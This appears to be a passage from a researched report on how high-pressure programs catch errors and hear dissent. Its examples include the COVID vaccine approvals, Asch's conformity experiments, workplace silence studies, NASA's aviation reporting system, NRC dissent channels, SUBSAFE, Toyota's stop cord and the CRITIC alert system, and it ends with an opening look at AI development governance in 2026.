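| From announced results to permission | Same day | 32 days (Pfizer) |
| From permission to first halt | 15 days (Cutter) | 45 days (Johnson & Johnson) |
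| Reported harm behind the halt | 6 polio cases among about 400,000 people | 6 clotting cases among 6.8 million people |

Pfizer's vaccine trial enrolled more than 43,000 people and randomly assigned them to the vaccine or a placebo. There were 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. Independent monitoring boards could see who had received the vaccine, while the companies could not, and could recommend stopping a trial. Two trials paused that autumn after participants fell ill, including AstraZeneca's American trial, which remained on hold for almost seven weeks.

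President Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. In September nine companies publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines were safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted at least half the participants to be followed for at least two months after their final dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the rule, so on 6 October the FDA published it in briefing papers for its outside advisers. Trump called it a "political hit job". Ten days later Pfizer's chief executive said the company would not apply before late November.

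Pfizer announced its results on 9 November. The FDA's outside advisers debated them in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour of the vaccine, with one abstention. The FDA authorized it the next day. Newspapers reported that the White House had told the head of the FDA to authorize it that day or resign, an account he disputed. The advisers had already reviewed the data and voted, so the pressure could speed up the authorization by only a few hours.

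The same agency had given way to pressure earlier in the year. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 on weak evidence, then revoked the authorization in June. In August its head exaggerated the benefits of blood plasma at an event with Trump and then apologized. Neither treatment had to meet a published standard like the two-month rule or pass a public vote by advisers. This suggests those checks helped, though vaccines for healthy people would probably have received more caution anyway. The two-month rule did not expose an unsafe vaccine, and waiting did harm, since COVID-19 was killing about a thousand Americans a day by early November.

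Vaccine manufacturing also failed again, as it had in the Cutter outbreak. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore factory that the government had paid to prepare for the pandemic contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from another vaccine. Quality checks caught the mistake, and the FDA had not yet cleared the factory, so no contaminated dose reached the public.

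On 13 April 2021 federal agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Six women had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts, and one had died. The vaccine's trial had given it to about 22,000 people, too few to measure so small a risk. One case had occurred in the trial, in a 25-year-old man in October 2020. The trial stopped for eleven days, but investigators did not conclude that the vaccine was responsible. By the end of the April pause the agencies had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million vaccinated people. The risk was highest for women under 50, at about 7 per million. The agencies allowed vaccinations to resume after ten days, with a warning. Some doctors thought the pause would frighten people away from vaccines and cause more deaths than it prevented.

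### What the better programs had in common

Los Alamos and Operation Warp Speed both spent money to avoid depending on one design. Los Alamos ran tests that counted spontaneous fissions, Warp Speed ran tests that counted infections, and the results of both were hard to dispute. Leaders in both programs risked waste before the results came in, but generally waited for them before making irreversible decisions. The government failed to wait with Cutter's vaccine, allowing injections before anyone knew whether the factories could reliably kill the virus.

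Operation Warp Speed centralized money and manufacturing but left the safety decision to a regulator that had existed for decades and had gained power over vaccines because of the Cutter outbreak. The Manhattan Project had no outside regulator. Its scientists corrected one another mainly because they all wanted the bomb to work, and that shared goal did little to protect people near the plants and nothing to help Szilard's petition.

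These programs are famous successes, so they are as biased a sample as the famous disasters. Vaccine researchers already had years of work on coronaviruses behind them, and all six vaccines might have failed against another disease. The timing was also lucky, because Pfizer's results arrived six days after the election. Nobody knows whether the two-month rule would have stayed in place if they had arrived two weeks before the election.

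## Experiments and surveys on speaking up at work

The senior physicists at Los Alamos who always agreed with Niels Bohr had nothing to fear from him. Psychologists have studied this kind of agreement since the 1950s, in classrooms and offices where nobody risked arrest. Their results help separate the ordinary causes of silence from terror, which is hard to do from Soviet or Chinese history alone.

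### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure*, by the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), describes an experiment disguised as an eyesight test. In each of 18 rounds, seven to nine male college students in a classroom took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were Asch's helpers, and in 12 rounds the helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

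The 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds, though about a quarter of the subjects never did. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), a longer account, adds that 27% yielded at least eight times out of twelve. The helpers had instructions not to argue with the subject or look surprised at his answers, so the pressure came only from their agreement with each other.

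Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some had decided that the majority must be right. Others had suspected it was wrong but went along anyway, and a few thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so. If employees do the same, a survey that asks them how often they hold back will give too low a figure.

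When one other person in the room answered correctly, subjects made a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when that person wrongly chose a line further off than the majority's.

Asch also tested what happened when the subject lost his ally. If the ally joined the majority halfway through, the subject's errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had an ally. If the ally left for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. A boss who wins over a critic may therefore do more to silence the critic's colleagues than one who transfers him. Robert Lund may have had this effect on Thiokol's engineers when he changed sides before the Challenger launch, although they had already given up trying to persuade their managers.

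### How well the result has held up

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying another group one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered the rate to 25%. They also asked political questions, and 72% of subjects agreed that trade unions should have more power when the helpers said so, compared with 29% when the helpers said the opposite. An earlier meta-analysis that they cite pooled 44 close replications and found an average error rate of 25%, so the effect is real but probably somewhat smaller than Asch found.

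Textbooks tend to leave out part of the result. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about two-thirds of the answers under pressure were independent, and that some people may have gone along because they doubted their own eyes.

Nearly all the subjects in these experiments were students, and in Bern they did not know the helpers. It isn't clear whether dissent is easier among friends. At one of Asch's three colleges the helpers were often the subject's acquaintances, and the error rate there was not significantly different. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, subjects conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

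Comparing lines is also much easier than judging whether a rocket is safe. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which 90 people identified figures they had briefly seen, alongside two helpers who gave wrong answers. Offering money for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because people who badly want to be right and can't tell the answer will give more attention to what everyone else thinks. Engineers on an urgent, dangerous project often face the same uncertainty and pressure, so raising the stakes may not make them more independent.

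### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full time in finance, consulting and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or superior, followed by problems with how the organization worked. Most people gave more than one reason for their silence.

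| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Too junior or inexperienced | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
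| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

The 85% figure is easy to misuse because it counts anyone who had ever held back. About half of the same people said they were generally comfortable raising concerns. The participants were volunteers from part-time business classes who knew the study was about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with an experience to report.

One man said he had become a "yes man" after his boss told him to shut up. But Prendergast's explanation of yes-men, that they shade their reports to earn more, accounts for only some of the reasons in the table. People worried more about labels and relationships than about formal punishment. A label can harm the work, because colleagues stop sharing information with a "troublemaker". Legal protection against dismissal would not help with that, or with the belief that speaking up is pointless.

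Silence also hides how many people share a concern. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Those colleagues were potential allies of the kind that freed Asch's subjects, but they couldn't help if they also stayed silent in the meeting. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys that NYU Stern summarizes, Elizabeth Morrison and two colleagues found that feeling powerless was a key factor in silence, which fits the high ranking of junior status in the table.

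### When a high error count is a good sign

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a young researcher at Harvard, studied drug errors in eight units of two hospitals. She expected units with better leaders and teamwork to make fewer errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, she found the reverse. Recorded errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the rate was higher where staff rated their nurse manager more highly, with a correlation of 0.74. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

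Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. For example, if one ward made 20 errors and reported 15, and another made 40 and reported 5, the first ward's record would show three times as many errors even though it made half as many.

The details support her. The rate of errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with good coaching by the nurse manager. For errors that investigators also found by reading patients' charts, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, watched the units at work and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old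 who had been bad."

Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knows how many errors the units really made. In a later study of other nursing units, those with better safety habits reported fewer drug errors and patient falls over the next six months. A low count can therefore mean either that a unit is safe or that its staff are afraid to report errors.

Outsiders can check whether a unit makes more errors or just reports more of them by looking for errors themselves, as the investigators did with the charts, and comparing the results with what staff reported. A program chief who skips this check and reprimands the unit with the most reported incidents may be punishing the most honest one, and the other units will notice. Confidential reporting schemes try to avoid this by keeping reports away from the people who hand out punishment.

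### Sincere critics and appointed ones

An organization that worries about too much agreement can appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three people whose arguments the experimenters had scripted. Two agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high payment, either as his own view or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases.

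Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held, while a sincere dissenter did more to make people think in new directions. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), varied whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion and measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any version of the devil's advocate, even one who really held the view he had been assigned. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist).

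A program that has dismissed its real critics therefore can't fully replace them by assigning the role to someone loyal. But Nemeth measured thinking and ideas, not whether groups with a sincere dissenter avoided more disasters. An appointed critic who can run tests is also in a stronger position than one who can only argue, because a cracked seal is evidence whether or not he was sincere when he looked for it. The allies in Asch's experiments were also acting, and they were effective because the subjects didn't know it.

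### Safety and lack of time

Researchers now usually discuss these findings in terms of psychological safety, the belief that people can admit mistakes and raise problems without embarrassment or punishment. They also treat silence and speaking up, which they call "voice", as separate behaviors, because someone who volunteers ideas may still hide bad news. *When is silence golden*, a meta-analysis covering 63,134 employees, found that psychological safety accounted for much of the explained variation in silence, while autonomy mattered more for voice. *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire* found a similar pattern, with psychological safety having a correlation of −0.31 with withholding concerns but only 0.12 with speaking up. Making people feel safe may therefore remove a reason for silence without giving them much reason to speak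 up.

The links with leadership look stronger. *A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis of the relationship between voice behavior, transformational leadership and psychological capital* reports a correlation of 0.46 between speaking up and having an inspiring, supportive leader. But the results varied a lot between studies, and a correlation can't show whether good leaders encourage people to speak or outspoken people think better of their leaders.

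Exhaustion is also associated with silence. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 84 studies of 34,975 people and found that burnout was more strongly associated with silence than with a lack of voice. The associations were larger outside the West. These findings are relevant to crash programs because they often overwork their staff, although silence may cause burnout as well as result from it.

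Few experiments directly test whether deadlines stop people reporting errors. The closest well-known one is about helping a stranger. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. Each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The two groups had only eight and ten people, so the true gap could be much smaller. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students didn't realize the man needed help, while others felt torn because the experimenter was relying on them to arrive.

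Hospital nurses show something similar in ordinary work. In a later study, Edmondson and a colleague observed 26 nurses in nine hospitals known for good nursing. The nurses ran into a problem such as a missing drug or broken equipment about once an hour. They used a quick fix for 93% of these problems and told somebody who might prevent a recurrence in only 7% of cases. The nurses had patients waiting, and fear explains little of how rarely they reported problems, since reporting a missing drug accuses nobody in particular.

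### From the office to a state program

These findings suggest that a government could abolish every punishment for dissent and still hear too little of it, because embarrassment, haste and a unanimous group are enough to keep many people quiet. The sizes of the effects are a poor guide to behavior in a secret weapons program, where the penalties for dissent can be much heavier. Asch's subjects could walk away after twenty minutes, but an engineer who loses a security clearance may lose the only employer in the field, and Soviet geneticists risked prison. Having an ally also helps much less when both people can be punished. The defenders of genetics at the 1948 session in Moscow had one another as allies, yet all but one recanted after learning that the party had backed Lysenko.

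On the other hand, higher stakes may make people more willing to speak up. Many of the silences that Milliken and colleagues recorded were about lazy coworkers and unfair pay, whereas Boisjoly expected an explosion. The 85% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many engineers would hide a lethal fault.

A bigger gap is that most of this research measures whether people speak up, or say they would, but not how managers respond. The Challenger teleconference would do fairly well by that measure, since the engineers argued against the launch for hours, yet the launch went ahead. An earlier meta-analysis found that employees who suggest improvements tend to have better job performance and those who warn of problems tend to have worse, perhaps partly because supervisors do much of the rating. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* describes one study that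 looked at patient deaths. In it, Bilotta and colleagues found that staff speaking up accounted for 39% of the association between how fairly an organization treated its staff and how many patients died. This is still a correlation, and it doesn't show which warnings managers acted on.

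## How long-running safety systems protect reports, reviews and the power to stop

On 30 April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began inviting pilots to report dangerous mistakes, including their own. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA received no reports in the first six months. Pilots had plenty of mistakes to report, but the FAA could also suspend their licences. A similar system run by a different agency now receives about 10,000 reports a month.

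### Aviation reports that go to NASA

The FAA acted because a TWA airliner had hit a mountain near Dulles Airport, outside Washington, on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's instructions and descended too early. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, explains that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. According to AOPA, United also told the FAA, which didn't know what to do with the information.

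The pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which already had researchers studying human error and had no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for it.

Each report has a strip with the sender's name on it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the sender for details. NASA then returns the strip to the sender, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report. If the danger looks serious, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.

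The FAA also offers limited immunity. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can still find that a pilot broke a regulation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
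- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the last condition. The FAA cannot use the report itself as evidence, so the immunity matters when the agency learns of the violation some other way, perhaps from a controller. NASA does pass on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. Immunity isn't the only motive for reporting, since AOPA found that about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules.

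ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports a current rate of over 10,000 a month and a total of 2.3 million, though ASRS received only 8,846 in February 2026. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 government filing, shows that about 85% of the reports come through airlines' internal reporting systems. Most reports therefore reach an employer first, and NASA's earlier paper warned that companies may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or $24 each.

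NASA can't make anyone act on a report. In the system's first three months, according to Billings, it sent out 130 alerts and received 108 replies, 70 of which led to action. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and people who volunteer reports aren't a representative sample. A rise in reported near misses may therefore mean more danger or more reporting, the same ambiguity that Edmondson found in hospital wards. NASA says the reports contributed to several reforms, including a 1981 rule against idle conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

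The FAA's own reporting channels still have the problem that NASA's system was designed to avoid. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes how a working group had recommended moving or closing the helicopter route after an earlier incident in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter there, but the FAA did neither. At a hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an investigator said that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

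The investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates all civil aviation accidents in the country, as its chair told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). But the board can only recommend changes. According to FedScoop, Homendy complained that aviation authorities had for decades ignored or rejected the board's advice on preventing such collisions. She added that many people had been afraid to talk to the investigators. The board's independence had helped it discover the danger but gave it no power over the helicopter route.

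### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress went further with nuclear power than the FAA had with pilots' reports, by taking regulation away from the agency with the conflict of interest. From 1954, the same five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were responsible for promoting civilian nuclear power and for deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to license. At hearings in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about the safety rules it was defending.

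A law passed in October 1974 abolished the commission. Its research and weapons work went to a new agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Licensing and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 and has no duty to promote reactors.

The NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and their habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Congress had also left the weapons plants out of the division, so the agency that made plutonium at Hanford continued to judge the safety of its own work, mostly in secret. Congress did not create an outside board to review those plants until 1988, and that board can recommend changes but cannot order them.

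### Two official channels for dissent

The NRC gives its staff two formal ways to disagree. Before the agency makes its final decision, an employee can refuse to approve a document and explain why, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Staff can also challenge an agency decision by filing a Differing Professional Opinion, which NRC (2014) describes as a way to bring their views to the highest levels of management. Three people review the case, one of them chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

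*Stifling Dissent*, a review of federal dissent channels by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that resolve disagreements, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's does, from those that only make sure leaders hear about them. In a channel that resolves disagreements, somebody has to answer the technical argument. Agencies where most disagreements are technical are more likely to have this kind of channel.

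Many NRC employees would still rather not use the process. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a Differing Professional Opinion. The share who felt unable to report a suspected violation of law for fear of reprisal rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%. The NRC had intervened at power plants where fewer workers reported such fears. The group's *Chillin’ at the NRC* describes an older survey in which nearly a fifth of staff expected that using the process would hurt their careers. The group has long criticized the NRC, but these figures come from surveys of the agency's own employees.

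These figures measure fear of retaliation, and it is much harder to find out how often retaliation took place. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) quotes a 2014 NRC report acknowledging that the perception of retaliation alone can discourage people. Renee Pedersen, who had run the agency's dissent programs for years, then wrote a 100-page study of reprisal, which the NRC circulated internally in January 2018, the month she retired. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, brought it to public attention after a records request. Congress later required the NRC to explain what it had done about the resulting recommendations, and the agency responded with its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. POGO heard from federal employees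 who had used such channels, only some of whom had faced reprisal for it.

POGO found few public cases, at any agency, in which a dissent channel changed a decision. One well-known attempt was by Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 2013 he argued that the plant should close until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The reviewers disagreed, the NRC rejected his appeal the next year, and the plant kept running. The reviewers may well have been right. A low success rate doesn't prove that a channel is useless, because some dissenters are mistaken and managers may prepare decisions more carefully when they know they might have to defend them.

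The State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats challenge foreign policy, a field where no test can settle disagreements. In April 1970, about 250 employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia. President Nixon wanted to fire them, but the American Foreign Service Association recounts that the department resisted and they kept their jobs. The department set up the channel soon afterwards. An employee sends a message to the secretary of state and other senior officials, the policy planning staff handles it, and a senior official must reply. Department rules forbid reprisals and revealing who wrote a message.

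Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, in what is now Bangladesh, was the first to test the new openness. In April 1971 he let his staff send a telegram condemning American silence about killings by the Pakistani army. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) notes that the telegram won support inside the department but did not change policy. Nixon's government soon recalled Blood from Dhaka, which gave others little encouragement to use the channel.

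Diplomats have sent almost nine messages a year on average, with a record 33 in 1977. In the same issue, The Foreign Service Journal (2023) argues that strong dissents have influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. That is plausible but hard to check, and influence years later doesn't help anyone who wants to stop a decision this month. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* quotes an official who admitted he didn't read embassy cables when he was busy. He thought a memo was far more effective if a policymaker had to tick a yes or no box on it. Non-concurrence at the NRC is more like that memo, because it becomes part of the paperwork for a decision that somebody still has to make.

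### SUBSAFE and the submarines that came back

The US Navy built one of the strictest approval systems inside a secret military program. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive in the Atlantic with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a broken pipe joint that let in seawater. The flooding probably shut down the reactor, and ice in the air system then kept the crew from emptying the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

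The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with about 400 bad joints. The shipyard had good evidence of a problem, but it had no time in its schedule to find out how widespread the problem was.

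In December 1963 the Navy set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, which covers the parts that keep the sea out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, the builder must keep records of the material, the work and the tests. If a record is missing, inspectors treat the part as unacceptable even if it is probably fine. Anyone who later opens a certified joint must document the work and have the joint approved again. SUBSAFE requires people who want to dive to prove that the submarine is fit to do so, whereas Thiokol's engineers had been expected to prove before the Challenger launch that the booster would fail.

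The officers who manage a submarine's budget and schedule cannot change SUBSAFE's technical requirements themselves. They have to ask the ship design and engineering office for an exception, an arrangement similar to the one the Columbia board recommended for NASA. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) explained the program to Congress after the Columbia accident, when Sullivan headed that office. Separate safety staff audit the work.

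The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost one since.

| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to April 1963 | 16 | 3 years |
| 1946 to April 1963 only | 3 | 6 years |
| After April 1963 | 1 | One loss in more than 63 years |

The exception was Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had put off much of her SUBSAFE work so that she could return to sea sooner. She was not certified, so the Naval Sea Systems Command is right that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. But nobody knows why Scorpion sank, so it isn't clear that the postponed work would have saved her.

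The contrast in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that the number of losses depends on the counting method. The period since 1946 is a fairer comparison because the earlier years included a world war and much more primitive boats. If losses had been equally likely in every year since 1946, the chance that at least three of the four would fall before SUBSAFE would be about 3%. But the Navy created the program because Thresher sank, so including that loss exaggerates the contrast. Without Thresher, the chance rises to about 12%.

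The Navy also immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go, according to the Naval Submarine League. The two other submarines lost after 1945 and before Thresher were Cochino, which had a battery fire, and Stickleback, which collided with another ship. Better pipe joints would not have prevented either accident. The bad joints found on Thresher are better evidence for SUBSAFE than the table, because the program was designed to remove that specific danger.

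SUBSAFE also depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. The records showed passing results until a colleague noticed they had been altered. None of the submarines sank, but an auditor who reads test results without repeating any tests can miss this kind of fraud indefinitely.

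### When workers pull the cord

A SUBSAFE inspector can withhold a certificate, but most dangerous work has every approval when it starts, and workers may notice a problem only after it begins. Many oil companies, builders and government laboratories therefore give all workers the authority to stop work. When a worker pulls Toyota's cord, the best-known form of this stop-work authority, a light comes on and a team leader walks over. The line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that worker's station.

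Workers can therefore pull the cord when they only suspect a fault. The leader thanks them, and a false alarm wastes a minute or two. If each pull halted the factory for a day, workers would wait until they were certain and would catch only the most obvious faults.

A factory in Fremont, California, shows how much depends on the managers. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bitter disputes with its workers. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened it together, rehired many of its former workers and taught them Toyota's methods, including the cord. Within about two years, its cars had nearly as few defects as those from Toyota's plants in Japan. The workers had evidently been able to notice defects all along, but the cord deserves only part of the credit for the improvement, because they had also received training and better job security.

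Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig formally had stop-work authority, and both BP and the rig's owner told them that anyone could halt an unsafe job. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test gave readings that should have warned the crew that oil and gas were entering the well. The crew and BP's managers on the rig discussed the readings, accepted a harmless explanation and carried on. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people. Fear may have played some part, since the well was weeks behind schedule, but people who have convinced themselves that a job is safe see no reason to stop it. A rule requiring work to stop whenever the test gave an unexplained reading would have been more useful than individual permission to object.

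### Getting urgent news to the president

In the 1950s, American intelligence staff abroad were willing to send bad news, but it arrived too late. President Eisenhower learned of the Soviet satellite Sputnik 24 hours after its launch, according to *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, a history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. During the Suez crisis of 1956, one NSA alert took seven hours to leave the agency's building.

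On 21 July 1958 the agencies introduced a procedure called CRITIC. A person in the field who has information that might need the president's immediate attention marks the message CRITIC and sends it by the fastest available route. It goes to all the main intelligence agencies and two air force commands at the same time, so no single office can hold it back. Officials in Washington then decide whether to send it to the White House.

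The primary document, Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a formerly secret article released in 1994, supports almost exactly the common claim that CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one. A study of reporting during a 1957 crisis between Turkey and Syria found an average of nine and a half hours. The average fell to about an hour and a half in CRITIC's first few months, and to "an hour or less" by the end of its first year. These times cover delivery from the field to intelligence users in Washington, not to the president. The official goal was about ten minutes, which few messages achieved.

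Much of the improvement came before the special communications network was completed in 1961. Changing who received a message and how staff handled it apparently accounted for most of the time saved. The network had stalled for years because each of the armed services had to pay for part of it and had other priorities. They cooperated after Eisenhower ordered them to.

Tidwell also listed the faults. Some people wrote far too much, and one message reached 3,000 groups of characters, which would have taken at least half an hour to transmit. Another sender addressed a message personally to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so the officials who needed it had to wait while someone woke him in the middle of the night to release it. Some staff in Washington expected every message to be major news. But a troop movement that meant nothing to the person who saw it might mean a great deal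 to someone with five similar reports, so the system had to tolerate many messages that turned out to be unimportant.

A CRITIC message can arrive quickly and still be wrong. On 4 August 1964 an intercept station in Vietnam used CRITIC to warn of a coming attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night in response to the supposed attack, which an NSA historian later concluded never happened. CRITIC also carries news about foreign governments, which rarely embarrasses its recipients, and it was not designed for telling a president that his favourite project is failing.

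### Secrecy, a deadline and a determined superior

Several of these systems can work under secrecy. SUBSAFE and CRITIC have operated inside classified programs from the start, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that diplomats can classify their dissents. NASA's reporting system would be the hardest to run in secret. Removing a name hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if only six people in a secret laboratory understand a component, readers can guess who wrote a report about it. The FAA could also hand its reports to NASA because NASA had no stake in enforcement, but a secret program would have to find outsiders with the right clearances and no stake in the result.

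A short deadline does more harm to the dissent channels, because a review that takes months can't affect a launch next week unless the launch has to wait for it. SUBSAFE's great advantage is that the submarine has to wait, and the tests on Thresher's joints show the danger of going without that requirement. But Scorpion shows the limits of this protection, since the Navy got her back to sea early without breaking the rules, by postponing the safety work. Toyota's cord suits a hurried project surprisingly well, but only for faults that a team leader can fix in minutes.

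None of the systems is safe from a superior determined to get rid of it. CRITIC worked because Eisenhower wanted it. Navy leaders have good reason to keep SUBSAFE, because they lose their own ships and sailors if it fails. A regulator that mainly protects the public has fewer defenders inside the government. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who objected that the president had given no cause. The 1974 law separated the NRC from the officials who promoted reactors, but not from the president, who appoints its commissioners.

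Legal independence still has some value against such a superior, because he has to act in the open. Newspapers reported Hanson's dismissal within days, and members of Congress could protest. If a president removed the chief safety reviewer of a classified program, most of the people who might object would never learn the post existed.

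## How error correction stands in AI development in late 2026

No government is publicly known to run a single project to build frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models, compete with each other for customers, staff and investors, and so do the leading Chinese developers. These companies are rushing as they would in a crash program, but without a central command. During 2026, however, the US government began to direct the American companies much more, through requests, warnings and one drastic order.

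### What governments run themselves

The closest American program to a centralized mobilization for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by an order signed on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to Power Magazine. The Department of Energy is building a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and AI systems, and in February 2026 it named 26 scientific and technical challenges for the mission (Department of Energy, 2026). The energy secretary carries out the order under the general leadership of the president's science adviser (House Republican Policy Committee, *Launching the Genesis Mission*). The two officials direct the use of AI in government research but have no say over which models AI companies train or release.

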